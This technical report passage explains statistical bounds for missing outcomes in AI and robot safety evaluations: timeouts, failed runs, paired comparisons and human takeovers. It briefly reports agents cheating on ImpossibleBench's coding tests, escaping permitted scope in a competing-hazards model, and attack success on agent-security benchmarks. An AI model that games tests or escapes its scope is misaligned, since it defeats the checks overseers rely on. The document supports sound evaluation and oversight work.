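When a measure combines several trials into one result, the width of the bounds no longer equals the missing share. An example is *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can tell when they need to ask a question before acting. In one task, a group is choosing an apartment, and one person's preference between two of the options is unknown. The model should choose an apartment if the same one is best either way, and ask if the best choice depends on the missing preference.

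Each task of the first kind is paired with one of the second kind, and a model gets credit for the pair only if it makes the right decision in both. Three pairs form a group, and under the strictest measure, the model gets credit only if all six decisions are right. These are measures of success, so in the worst case every missing response counts as a failure.

One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, received 8,640 tasks. In 185 of them, its response hit the length limit before it was complete, even after Li and colleagues retried with larger limits. The table shows how those 185 missing responses affect each measure. A unit is one decision, one pair or one group of six. It is undecided if the missing responses could still change its result.

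| Measure | Units | Units with a gap | Undecided units | Worst case | Best case | After dropping units with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 8,640 | 185 | 185 | 83.46% | 85.60% | 85.29% |
| Pairs | 4,320 | 168 | 144 | 70.12% | 73.45% | 72.95% |
| Groups of six | 1,440 | 144 | 24 | 34.86% | 36.53% | 38.73% |

The interval is 2.14 percentage points wide for single decisions (185/8,640) and 3.33 points wide for pairs (144/4,320). It is wider for pairs because there are half as many pairs as decisions, but the number of undecided units falls only from 185 to 144.

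The 185 missing responses fall in 168 pairs, of which 17 are missing both responses and 151 are missing one. In 24 of those 151, the model made the wrong decision in the task with a recorded response, so the pair failed regardless of the missing response. The other 127 pairs and the 17 missing both responses could still succeed, which gives the total of 144.

Larger groups strengthen both effects. A group of six is more likely to contain a gap, and 144 of the 1,440 groups (10%) do. But it is also more likely to contain an observed mistake, which decides the result for 120 of those 144 groups. The remaining 24 undecided groups make the interval 1.67 points wide, narrower than the interval for single decisions. A stricter measure also checks the content of all six answers. Every group contained an observed failure on that measure, so the rate is exactly 0% in both the worst case and the best.

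In the last column of the table, the rate for groups of six after dropping is 38.73%, which is above the best case. With single trials, the rate after dropping always lies inside the interval. It can fall outside here because Li and colleagues' complete-units figure leaves out every group with a gap, including the 120 that had certainly failed. Leaving out only the 24 undecided groups gives 502/1,416, or 35.5%, which is inside the interval.

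Safety evaluations often count a scenario as unsafe if the agent does something unsafe in any of several attempts. A scenario with a known unsafe attempt is therefore unsafe whatever happened in its missing attempts. If a scenario has a missing attempt and no known unsafe one, it could be either safe or unsafe. Suppose evaluators run 100 scenarios ten times each and lose the results of ten attempts, each in a different scenario. If the agent was safe in the other 990 attempts, the share of unsafe attempts is between 0% and 1%, but the share of unsafe scenarios is between 0% and 10%.

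Li and colleagues also used their bounds to test whether cut-off responses could explain the gap between two of GPT-OSS-120B's results. The model made the right decision in at least 83.46% of tasks, but its full answers passed the content checks in only 32.57%. Counting all 185 cut-off responses as fully correct raises the second figure to just 34.71%, so they can't account for the difference.

### Adding sampling error

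Li and colleagues note that their bounds describe missing outcomes and are not confidence intervals. The same is true of every interval so far in this section. The 1% and 6% are limits on the unsafe rate in the 500 planned trials, but a company that releases an agent cares about its long-run unsafe rate, the rate over an unlimited number of trials of the same kind. Even with no missing outcomes, 500 trials only give an estimate of that rate.

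The usual tool for rare events is the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. It assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of being unsafe. If the long-run unsafe rate were equal to the 95% upper limit, a test of the same size would have a 5% chance of producing no more unsafe trials than this one did. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller.

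The calculation is simple when evaluators see no unsafe trials at all. With a long-run rate p, the chance that 300 independent trials are all safe is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If evaluators observe 300 trials and all are safe, they can say with 95% confidence that the long-run rate of unsafe outcomes is no higher than about 1.0%.

Now suppose that three of the 300 outcomes are missing and the other 297 trials were safe. In the worst case, all three missing trials were unsafe. The upper limit is then about 2.6%, the value of p at which the chance of three or fewer unsafe trials in 300 is 5%. Dropping the three trials and calculating the limit from 0 unsafe trials in 297 gives 1.0%, almost the same as if no outcomes were missing. To get a limit of 1% while counting the three missing trials as unsafe, the evaluators would need to plan 773 trials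 in total, with no other missing outcomes and no observed unsafe results. If no outcomes were missing, 299 safe trials would be enough.

Putting k + m into a formula meant for observed events still gives a valid upper limit. If the evaluators had the complete record, they would count k + u unsafe trials, and the limit calculated from that number would be at least as high as the long-run rate in at least 95% of tests. The limit rises with the number of unsafe trials, and k + m is never smaller than k + u. The limit calculated from k + m is therefore at least as high as the one from the complete record, so its confidence is also at least 95%. This holds whatever caused the missing outcomes.

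In the 500-trial example, neither firm verdict holds under the exact limits. The upper limit for 30 unsafe trials in 500 is 8.05%, so the agent narrowly misses the 8% limit it seemed to pass. The 95% lower limit for 5 unsafe trials in 500 is about 0.4%, so the evaluators can't be 95% confident that the long-run rate is above 0.5%, although the rate in the test itself certainly was.

Running more trials reduces sampling error but doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes, because a bigger sample adds missing data as well as new observations (Manski, 2026). The table compares tests of different sizes in which evaluators lose 1% of the outcomes and see no unsafe trials among the rest.

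| Planned trials | Missing | 95% upper limit after dropping | 95% upper limit in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.10% | 1.35% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.01% | 1.10% |

The limit in the last column approaches 1% as evaluators run more trials, but never falls below it. If they drop the missing trials, the limit keeps shrinking towards zero. At 30,000 trials the two limits differ by a factor of about 110, entirely because dropping the missing trials assumes that they were like the rest.

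### What a confidence interval should cover

The exact upper limit suits a release decision, where only the top of the range matters. Evaluators who want to report both ends need a confidence interval, and they have to decide what it should contain.

With unlimited trials, the evaluators would know the long-run values of both bounds, but they still wouldn't know where the true rate lies between them. Horowitz and Manski's confidence intervals were designed to contain the entire range between these long-run bounds. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed a shorter interval designed to contain the true rate, wherever it lies in that range, but not necessarily the whole range.

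A 95% confidence interval for the true rate can be shorter than one that must cover both bounds, because the true rate is a single number. If the bounds are far apart, a true rate near the worst-case bound could realistically fall only above the interval, and one near the best-case bound only below it. The interval can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%, so it extends 1.645 standard errors beyond each bound instead of 1.96.

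The standard error of a bound r is √(r(1 − r)/n), where n is the number of trials. In the 500-trial example, it is 0.44 percentage points for the best case of 1% and 1.06 percentage points for the worst case of 6%.

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds alone | 1.00% | 6.00% |
| Interval for the true rate (1.645 standard errors) | 0.27% | 7.75% |
| Interval for the whole range (1.96 standard errors) | 0.13% | 8.08% |

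The shortcut breaks down when very few outcomes are missing. The two bounds are then close together, the true rate is near both of them, and the interval can miss it on either side. With nothing missing, extending by 1.645 standard errors at both ends would give only 90% confidence. Imbens and Manski noticed this problem with the simplest version of their method and replaced the fixed multiplier with a number C that solves

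Φ(C + (m/n)/SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here SE is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C is 1.645 with 25 of 500 outcomes missing, about 1.8 with only one missing, and 1.96 with none missing.

Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this final version relied on an assumption that Imbens and Manski had not stated. In effect, when the two bounds are very close together, the distance between them must be estimated unusually precisely. Here that distance is the share of trials with missing outcomes, and its standard error shrinks towards zero as the share does. The assumption is therefore a smaller worry for simple counts of missing trials than for many problems in economics.

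The normal approximation behind these intervals is a more serious weakness in safety work. It gives an upper end of 7.75%, whereas the exact limit is 8.05%. A release limit of 8% falls between the two, so the company should choose its method before it sees the results. The approximation gets worse as events become rarer. If no trials are unsafe and no outcomes are missing, both standard errors are zero, and the interval is the single point 0% even after only ten trials, a defect that exact limits don't have.

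### Repeated runs of the same task

Evaluators often run each task several times because a model can behave differently from one run to the next. The best-case and worst-case bounds for the planned trials stay the same, but the exact limits and standard errors above are no longer valid, because they assume independent trials. Two runs of one task share its wording, tools and opportunities for harm, so an agent that skips the backup in one run will probably skip it in another.

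Suppose the 300 safe trials were 30 scenarios run ten times each. In the extreme case, the agent does the same thing in every run of a scenario, so the nine repeats add no information about how it would behave in a new scenario. That leaves 30 independent results, and the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, compared with 1.0% for 300 independent trials. Most real cases fall between these two. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 5%.

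Clustered methods deal with this by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis. The evaluators calculate a best-case and a worst-case rate for each scenario, then measure how much these rates vary across scenarios. They can use a formula for clustered standard errors, or a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples scenarios with all their runs. Neither works when every trial is known to be safe, because there is no variation to measure.

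A cautious alternative for rare events is to count the scenarios with at least one unsafe or missing run and apply the exact limit to that count. The result also limits the unsafe rate per run, because the share of unsafe runs can't exceed the share of scenarios with an unsafe run. The limit depends on how the missing runs are spread across scenarios. It is about 15% if the three missing runs all belong to one scenario (a count of 1 in 30) and about 24% if they belong to three different scenarios (3 in 30).

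## How do the bounds work when two systems are compared?

Evaluators often want to know whether one system is safer than another, for example whether a new version of an agent is safer than the one it would replace. Outcomes can be missing from both tests, and the missing outcomes may be unsafe much more often for one version than for the other. Bounds on the difference between the two unsafe rates have to allow for this.

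### Opposite assignments

Call the systems A and B, and give each its own counts: n_A planned trials, k_A known unsafe trials and m_A missing outcomes for A, and likewise for B. The difference p_A − p_B is largest if all of A's missing trials were unsafe and all of B's were safe. It is smallest if all of A's were safe and all of B's were unsafe. The bounds are therefore

k_A/n_A − (k_B + m_B)/n_B ≤ p_A − p_B ≤ (k_A + m_A)/n_A − k_B/n_B

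The width of the interval is m_A/n_A + m_B/n_B, the sum of the two systems' shares of missing outcomes. The counts alone don't justify a narrower interval, because they contain nothing that links A's missing outcomes to B's. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) notes that Horowitz and Manski's bounds for experiments reduce to these bounds when researchers have no background data on the participants.

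Suppose the 500-trial agent from the earlier sections is a new version, with 5 known unsafe trials and 25 missing outcomes. The old version also had 500 trials, with 20 known unsafe and 25 missing.

| How evaluators count the missing trials | Old version | New version | Old minus new (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 4.21% | 1.05% | +3.16 |
| All safe | 4% | 1% | +3 |
| All unsafe | 9% | 6% | +3 |
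| Old version's unsafe, new version's safe | 9% | 1% | +8 |
| Old version's safe, new version's unsafe | 4% | 6% | −2 |

The new version could be anywhere from 2 percentage points more dangerous to 8 points safer. It is more dangerous only if its missing trials include at least 16 more unsafe ones than the old version's. If we assume independent trials and extend each end by 1.645 standard errors to account for sampling error, the range widens to between 4.3 points more dangerous and 10.2 points safer.

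There is a quick way to see whether missing outcomes leave the order of two systems open. The bounds on the difference include zero exactly when the two single-system intervals overlap or touch. Here the new version's interval runs from 1% to 6% and the old version's from 4% to 9%, so they overlap. (This shortcut works for the bounds but not for confidence intervals, which can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.)

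Evaluators can use the same opposite assignments to bound a ratio of unsafe rates. The old version's rate is between 0.67 (4/6) and 9 (9/1) times the new version's. If the new version had no known unsafe trials, the ratio would have no upper limit.

### Why one rule for both systems is not enough

Counting every missing trial as unsafe instead of safe raises A's rate by m_A/n_A and B's by m_B/n_B, so the difference between the rates changes only by m_A/n_A − m_B/n_B. If the missing shares are equal, the difference doesn't change at all, even if half of the trials are missing. This is why the difference in the example is exactly 3 points whether the missing trials are all counted as safe or all as unsafe. The agreement between those two results is not evidence that the missing trials don't matter.

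The two one-rule results are the extremes only under an extra assumption, that missing trials are equally dangerous in both systems. If a fraction b of the missing trials was unsafe in each system, the difference is

(k_A + b × m_A)/n_A − (k_B + b × m_B)/n_B

As b goes from 0 to 1, this changes linearly from one single-rule result to the other. But evaluators compare two systems because they suspect that one is more dangerous, so they can rarely assume that the missing trials are equally dangerous in both.

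When only one system has missing outcomes, the one-rule results are the true bounds, because there is nothing in the other system to assign.

Medical researchers have long used opposite assignments. In *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, Higgins, White and Wood (2008) compared several rules on 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, against placebo. They divided the chance of improvement on the drug by the chance on placebo, so a ratio above 1 favours haloperidol. The combined ratio was 1.90 if no missing patient improved and 1.16 if all of them did, and both confidence intervals were entirely above 1. Under opposite assignments, the ratio ranged from 0.94 to 2.42. Of all the analyses, only the assignment least favourable to the drug had a confidence interval that included 1.

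One of the 17 trials shows the reversal. Of the 29 patients on haloperidol, 17 were known to have improved and 11 had missing outcomes. Of the 29 on placebo, 7 were known to have improved and 18 had missing outcomes. Haloperidol leads by 17 to 7 if none of the patients with missing outcomes improved, and by 28 to 25 if all of them did. If only those on placebo improved, placebo leads by 25 to 17.

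The medical names for these scenarios can confuse readers who know the single-system bounds. Higgins and colleagues use "best-case scenario" to mean the one most favourable to the experimental treatment, which assumes bad outcomes for the control group's missing patients. *Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods* calls this scenario "best-worst-case" and its opposite "worst-best-case", and recommends running both in every meta-analysis.

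Researchers can also decide in advance what to do if the two scenarios disagree. *TARGET Protein*, a trial of extra protein for critically ill adults, counts the days that patients spend alive and out of hospital. Its analysis plan assigns 0 days to patients with missing outcomes in one group and 90 days to those in the other, then swaps the two values. The researchers do a more refined analysis only if the two versions lead to different conclusions.

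### A reanalysis of failed runs

In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a security benchmark presents a threat affects the measured success rate of attacks on an agent. One comparison tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with the benchmark's original wording and with a changed wording. An attack counted as committed if the agent used the harmful tool and never refused. Runs failed because the model produced no usable plan in 4.1% of cases with the original wording and 5.9% with the changed wording.

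Dropping failed runs could bias the comparison, so the researchers reported the effect under three rules. The attack success rate rose by 13.21 points when failed runs were dropped, by 12.04 points when they were all counted as not committed, and by 13.89 points when they were all counted as committed. Every 95% confidence interval was above zero, and the researchers concluded that the effect is robust to failed runs.

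The paper doesn't report results for opposite assignments, but its percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the counts. Each condition had 540 runs (36 tools, 5 tasks per tool and 3 repeats). The failure rates correspond to 22 and 32 failed runs, which leaves 518 and 508 known outcomes. The success rates among these were 20.85% and 34.06%, or 108 and 173 committed attacks. These counts reproduce all three published differences. The last two rows of the table are this report's calculation.

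| How the failed runs are counted | Original wording | Changed wording | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 108/518 | 173/508 | +13.21 |
| All not committed | 108/540 | 173/540 | +12.04 |
| All committed | 130/540 | 205/540 | +13.89 |
| Original committed, changed not committed | 130/540 | 173/540 | +7.96 |
| Original not committed, changed committed | 108/540 | 205/540 | +17.96 |

The failed runs could not have reversed the result in these 1,080 runs. Even under the least favourable assignment of outcomes to them, there would be 173 committed attacks with the changed wording and 130 without it. But the size of the effect is much less certain than the published estimates suggest. Those estimates span 1.85 percentage points, while the bounds span 10, from about +8.0 to +18.0. The first span is the difference between the shares of failed runs under the two wordings (10/540), and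 the second is their sum (54/540).

The narrower range is correct if attacks would have succeeded equally often in the failed runs of both conditions. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the wording changed the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points in the runs that worked.

The bounds still don't account for sampling error. The paper clusters its confidence intervals by tool, and their lower ends are between 6.3 and 7.0 points below the estimates. A similar margin below the +7.96 bound would put the lower end between about +0.9 and +1.7, just above zero. This range is rough because the true margin depends on how the failed runs are spread across tools.

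As with timeouts, whether the failed runs lack an outcome depends on the estimand. If the question is how often the agent carried out the attack in the benchmark as it was run, every failed run has an outcome and the difference is +12.04 points. The wider interval applies if the question is what the agent would have done with a usable plan.

Another comparison in the same study had many more failures. The researchers rewrote the tasks in a version of the benchmark used only for diagnosis, and 22.4% of Haiku 4.5's runs on it failed. With failed runs dropped, the success rate was 2.23 points lower than with the original wording. The same reconstruction gives 121 failed runs and 78 committed attacks for the rewritten version. The change is −5.6 points if all failed runs in both versions count as not committed, and +12.8 points if they all count as committed. If failed runs count as committed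 in one version but not in the other, the change is either −9.6 or +16.9 points, depending on which version. The published confidence interval, from −11.17 to +6.65 points, already included zero, but it covers only the sampling error after failed runs are dropped, and its upper end is about 10 points below the upper bound of +16.9.

### When equal missing shares still leave bias

Evaluators sometimes take similar failure rates as a sign that a comparison is fair. The bias identity shows when this is wrong. Write a_A and b_A for the unsafe rates among A's known and missing trials, and a_B and b_B for B's. If both systems have the same missing share s, the true difference minus the difference after dropping is

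s × [(b_A − a_A) − (b_B − a_B)]

Even if two systems are missing the same share of trials, the bias cancels only if the gap in outcomes between missing and known trials is also the same in both.

In the example of the two versions, both lost 25 of 500 trials. Perhaps the old version lost its trials in a power cut, and 1 of the 25 would have been unsafe. The new version might have lost its trials to a filter that stops dangerous commands, and 15 of the 25 would have been unsafe. The true unsafe rates are 4.2% for the old version (21/500) and 4.0% for the new one (20/500). If the missing trials are dropped, the rates appear to be 4.21% and 1.05%. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the filter hiding the new version's unsafe outcomes, even though both versions lost the same share of trials.

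*Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials* (Bell, Kenward and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about patients who leave medical trials, using data from a kidney cancer trial and a simulation. It also points out that unequal dropout doesn't always cause bias. For example, a system on a less reliable server can lose more outcomes at random. A large gap between two systems' shares of missing outcomes is still a reason to read the logs, since a system's own behaviour may have caused it.

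The problem remains even when both systems run the same tasks, because each may fail to finish different ones. If an old agent crashes on long tasks and a new one on tasks with large files, the two agents' remaining trials cover different kinds of work. If both systems fail to finish exactly the same tasks, the comparison is fair, but only for tasks that both can finish.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, evaluators run both systems on each task and compare the two outcomes. This usually reduces sampling error, because a task that is dangerous for one system is often dangerous for the other. But if evaluators analyse only complete pairs, they discard one system's known outcome whenever the other's is missing. If the old and new versions are each missing outcomes for 25 of the same 500 tasks, and no task is missing both outcomes, 50 pairs are incomplete.

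A pair scores +1 if only A was unsafe, −1 if only B was unsafe, and 0 if both had the same outcome. The average score over all planned pairs is the difference p_A − p_B. When only one outcome in a pair is known, it limits the scores the pair could have.

| What is known about the pair | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| A unsafe, B missing | 0 or +1 |
| A safe, B missing | −1 or 0 |
| B unsafe, A missing | −1 or 0 |
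| B safe, A missing | 0 or +1 |
| Both missing | −1, 0 or +1 |

Evaluators get the bounds by giving every incomplete pair its lowest possible score and then its highest. A pair adds 1/n to the width if one outcome is missing and 2/n if both are. The total width is again the sum of the two systems' missing shares, so pairing doesn't narrow the bounds on the difference. But evaluators who discard the known outcome when only one is missing needlessly double that pair's contribution to the width.

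The known outcome in an incomplete pair helps more when evaluators count the tasks on which the new version was unsafe and the old one was safe. A pair can't be in this group if the old version was unsafe or the new one was safe, even if the other outcome is missing. Suppose 50 of 500 pairs are incomplete, with 25 missing the new version's outcome and 25 missing the old version's. If the old version was unsafe in 5 of the first 25 and the new version was safe in 24 of the second 25, then 29 pairs are ruled out. Only the other 21 are uncertain, so the bounds are 4.2 points wide (21/500) instead of 10.

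Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, handled such exclusions carefully in a study of whether a hint helps an agent reach a checkpoint in a long task. They planned 92 pairs of runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with the hint and one with an uninformative message of the same length. A software error ended five of the runs with the uninformative message, but none of those with the hint. The original plan had no rule for runs cut short by an error. Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers wrote a rule excluding these runs, and they did not rerun them.

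In the 87 complete pairs, the agent reached the checkpoint 83 times with the hint and 57 times without it, a difference of 29.9 percentage points. Shao and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which uses only pairs whose two runs had different outcomes. Of the 32 such pairs, 29 favoured the hint. The researchers then repeated the test under both extreme assumptions about the five missing runs. The p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the hint had no effect, was 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ if all five reached the checkpoint and 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ if none did.

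The first p-value is the same as the one for the 87 complete pairs. This is possible only if the five restored pairs had matching outcomes, so all five partners with the hint must have reached the checkpoint. The full count is therefore 88 of 92 with the hint and between 57 and 62 without it. The difference is between 26/92 and 31/92, or 28.3 to 33.7 percentage points. Ignoring the five known partners would reduce the lower bound to 22.8 points (21/92). Because outcomes were missing only without the hint, the two assumptions that Shao and colleagues tested cover the full range of possibilities.

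They wrote the exclusion rule into the plan for a replication on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the replication lost only one pair. This time the hint made the agent less likely to reach the checkpoint, and this result also held under both assumptions.

Economists disagree about whether researchers reporting a single estimate should drop a participant whose outcome is known when the outcome of the other member of the pair is missing. Some argue that dropping incomplete pairs protects against bias if the chance of losing an outcome depends only on the features used for matching. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022) found little support for this in *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*. Even under that condition, using only complete pairs gives too much weight to the kinds of participant whose outcomes are rarely missing.

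For example, suppose half of the tasks involve files and half involve email. The new version's unsafe rate is 20 points lower than the old version's on file tasks and the same on email tasks, so the true average improvement is 10 points. Now suppose each version independently crashes on half of its file tasks, regardless of whether the run would have been unsafe, and never crashes on email tasks. Only a quarter of the file pairs are complete, so file tasks make up a fifth of the complete pairs, and the measured improvement is 4 points. If evaluators also keep the known outcomes from pairs in which the other outcome is missing, file tasks make up a third of each version's known outcomes, and the measured improvement is 6.7 points. Weighting each type of task by its planned share would recover the full 10 points.

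The choice can matter even when few outcomes are missing. Bai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that offered insurance to small businesses in Egypt. On average, 1.4% of outcomes were missing, but keeping the known partners changed the estimated effects by an average of 13.8%. The estimated loss of profit, for example, fell from 59.7 to 38.6.

Bai and colleagues generally recommend keeping the known partners, but they show that without assumptions about why outcomes are missing, either estimate can be closer to the truth. Fukumoto (2022), in *Nonignorable Attrition in Pairwise Randomized Experiments*, also proves that dropping whole pairs can leave bias, although it can give a more precise estimate than dropping only the missing members.

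## What can be concluded when people step in before the outcome is known?

A robot with a person standing by to stop it and the same robot running alone are different systems, each with its own unsafe rate. Evaluators often test only the supervised robot, because testing it alone could hurt someone. When the person takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done next, so the run is an unresolved episode for the unsupervised robot.

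### With and without the supervisor

Suppose a robot delivers supplies in a hospital while an attendant walks behind it, and the unsafe event is hitting a person during a delivery. The robot hits nobody in 500 deliveries, and the attendant takes over in 12 of them. All 500 outcomes are known for the robot and attendant together, and their unsafe rate in the test is 0%. For the robot alone, the outcomes of those 12 deliveries are missing.

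| How the delivery ended | Robot with attendant | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a takeover or a collision | Safe | Safe |
| Collision before any takeover | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Takeover, then no collision | Safe | Unresolved |
| Takeover, then a collision | Unsafe | Unresolved |

The last row is unresolved for the robot alone because the attendant may have caused the collision. The first two rows also assume that the robot would have done the same without the attendant. If people in the corridor step aside when they see the attendant, the uneventful deliveries make the robot look safer than it would be alone, and bounding the outcomes of the 12 takeovers does not correct for that.

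The rate that matters depends on how the hospital will use the robot. If an attendant will always follow it, the supervised rate is the relevant one. If one person will watch ten robots on a screen, the test provides little evidence of how well that person will do, but the rate for the robot alone shows how much the hospital would be relying on them.

In simulation, researchers can run a system with and without intervention and measure the difference. *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on 801 tasks, each with a disturbance planned partway through, such as moving the object the arm was about to grasp. The arm's original program completed 470 tasks. With the same step limit and an automatic recovery system that could step in when something went wrong, it completed 622. This total included 159 tasks that the program alone had failed, but the arm also failed 7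 that the program alone had completed.

Stepping in can also do more harm than good. In a further 90 cases, Yi and colleagues moved the object's destination by only 6 centimetres. The original program completed 79 of these, and the version with recovery completed only 67. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a worse case. A self-driving taxi misread a situation and dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its planner began to pull over instead of staying still. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the failure rate is lower with supervision than without it.

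### A procedure for unresolved episodes

Yang and colleagues describe how to report on the unsupervised system using data from supervised operation. The evaluators first specify the exact configuration they are asking about, running without protective intervention. They also specify the length of an episode and the unsafe event, which must either happen or not happen in each episode. They then count n episodes, of which k ended in a known unsafe event and m ended unresolved after an intervention. Every other episode must be known to be safe. The usual bounds, k/n and (k + m)/n, then apply.

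Their example has the same counts as the hospital robot: 500 episodes, with no known unsafe events and 12 takeovers whose outcomes are unresolved. The unsafe rate in those 500 episodes is therefore between 0% and 2.4%. To also allow for sampling error, they treat all 12 as unsafe and calculate the exact one-sided 95% upper limit, which is about 3.86%. If the evaluators dropped the 12 takeovers instead, the upper limit would be about 0.6%, based on no unsafe events in 488 episodes.

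Yang and colleagues state two assumptions behind the 3.86%: the episodes are independent and have the same chance of ending badly, and the evaluators classified the resolved ones correctly. Field data often violate the first assumption, since episodes from the same robot, work shift or site tend to resemble each other, and conditions change over time. In that case, Yang and colleagues call for an analysis that allows for the dependence or follows the rate over time.

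Evaluators can read the width of the range, 2.4%, from the intervention log only if the log counts exactly one intervention for each unresolved delivery and the intervention rate uses the same denominator. Suppose the log lists 15 interventions, but the attendant took over twice in one delivery and, in two others, took over only after the robot had finished and was returning to its dock. The intervention rate is then 3 per 100 deliveries, but only 12 deliveries, or 2.4%, are unresolved.

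The number of unknown outcomes also depends on which safeguards count as part of the system. If 4 of the 12 interventions came from an automatic brake that will stay on the robot after the attendant leaves, the brake is part of the system being evaluated. If the brake held and each delivery ended without a collision, those 4 outcomes are known to be safe, and the range shrinks to between 0% and 1.6%. An evaluator can tell which interventions to count this way only if the log separates the brake from the attendant. Yang and colleagues ask that records keep human takeovers, fallback systems and emergency stops apart.

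Operators can also use the intervention rate as a warning signal. When its upper confidence limit passes a preset threshold, they can slow the robot down, restrict where it goes or require a person to confirm its actions, without knowing how the interrupted episodes would have ended. But a rise in the rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it may mean that the robot has got worse or that a new attendant is more nervous than the last one.

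### Why a "precautionary" takeover is still unresolved

Attendants often describe a takeover as precautionary, meaning that they saw no immediate danger and stepped in to be safe. If they say this of 9 of the 12 takeovers and the evaluators count those 9 as safe, the range shrinks from 0–2.4% to 0–0.6%. Yang and colleagues reject this step because calling a takeover precautionary explains why the attendant acted but doesn't establish that the outcome would have been safe. That outcome depends on what the robot would have done in the seconds that followed, which the attendant didn't see either.

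There is some evidence on how interrupted runs would have ended. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a simulated household robot.

The robot plans 50 movements at a time and normally carries them out without checking its camera again. The monitor predicts what the camera should show if the plan is working and raises an alarm when the view differs too much from the prediction. In one set of ordinary runs, about 47% of those the monitor scored as high risk failed, compared with about 13% of the rest. These rates may not hold in normal use, because the set seems to combine every recorded failure with a matched sample of successes. Still, more than half of the high-risk runs succeeded despite their higher failure rate, so it would have been wrong to count them all as failures or all as successes.

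The opposite error is to judge an intervention by what came after it. *CANDID* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, tested a mechanism that replaces an agent's next action when the agent seems stuck in a loop. The scoring counts a replacement as a false positive if the task then failed. But the mechanism mostly acts on runs that are already going badly, and *CANDID* warns that such tasks may fail even when the replacement was reasonable. Whether a run fails or ends safely after an intervention doesn't show what would have happened without it.

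### Stops as competing events

Statisticians call an event that prevents another from happening a competing event. A human takeover is a competing event for the collision that might have followed it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* applies this idea to software agents. At each attempt, an agent can complete the task, stop safely on its own, escape its permitted scope, or carry on. A monitor that can end the run adds another possible ending.

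Each ending has a hazard, which is the chance that it happens at a given attempt if the run is still going. Let e be the hazard of escape and h the sum of the hazards of all the endings. If they stay constant, the chance that a run ends in an escape within K attempts is

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 2% chance of escaping and an 8% chance of completing the task, and that a monitor has a 10% chance of ending the run. With no limit on attempts, escapes make up 2/20 of all endings. In 1,000 runs we would expect 100 escapes, 400 completed tasks and 500 runs that the monitor stopped.

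The agent with its monitor has an escape rate of 10%, with no outcomes missing. For the agent without the monitor, the outcomes of the 500 stopped runs are unknown, so the rate is between 10% and 60%. Dropping the stopped runs would give 20% (100 of the other 500), but a good monitor stops the runs that look dangerous, so the remaining runs are not representative. For the same reason, the paper's method for estimating hazards from logs requires that runs be cut off only at a limit fixed in the design, not because of what the agent was doing.

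The formula also shows why evaluators have to fix the length of an episode. Suppose an agent is as likely to escape as to complete its task on each attempt, and it has ten attempts. If both chances are 1% per attempt, it escapes in 9.2% of runs, and if both are 10%, it escapes in 44.6%. With unlimited attempts, it escapes in 50% of runs in both cases.

Stopping a conversation can leave later events unobserved even when it stops because the model succeeded. *MedConceal* (2026) tests whether a model can find and address a worry that a simulated patient is hiding. Some of its conversations end as soon as the model succeeds, so any count of what the model does afterwards is necessarily zero. The benchmark excludes those counts from its main results because they give no information about behaviour.

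Readers of agent evaluations often can't tell how many runs ended in a stop. The competing-hazards paper audited 102 evaluations and found that 58 did not record safe stopping as an outcome. Another 26 recorded it as a separate outcome, 11 did so partly, 6 merged it with failure, and 1 could not be determined. Counting the partial and undetermined cases as full ones would raise the 26 to only 38. Only 20 evaluations recorded both safe stopping and violations as separate outcomes.

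ImpossibleBench, one of the benchmarks in the audit, sets coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. But ImpossibleBench did not record the flags as outcomes, so its results don't show how much of the fall came from runs that ended in a flag and how much came from the agent behaving differently in the other runs.

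### Replaying the moment of the takeover

In a simulator, evaluators can return to the point of intervention and see what would have happened without it. Liu and colleagues disturbed 1,080 runs of the household robot and saved the complete state of the simulation at the monitor's first alarm. They then continued each run from that state twice with the same random numbers, once without a repair and once with a new plan for the remaining movements, so both outcomes are known for each alarm.

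Liu and colleagues calculate two rates from these pairs. The rescue rate is the share of would-be failures that the repair turned into successes, and the harm rate is the share of would-be successes that it turned into failures. Their best repair method had a rescue rate of 16.9% and a harm rate of 2.8%. Both figures are for a single repair, with later alarms switched off.

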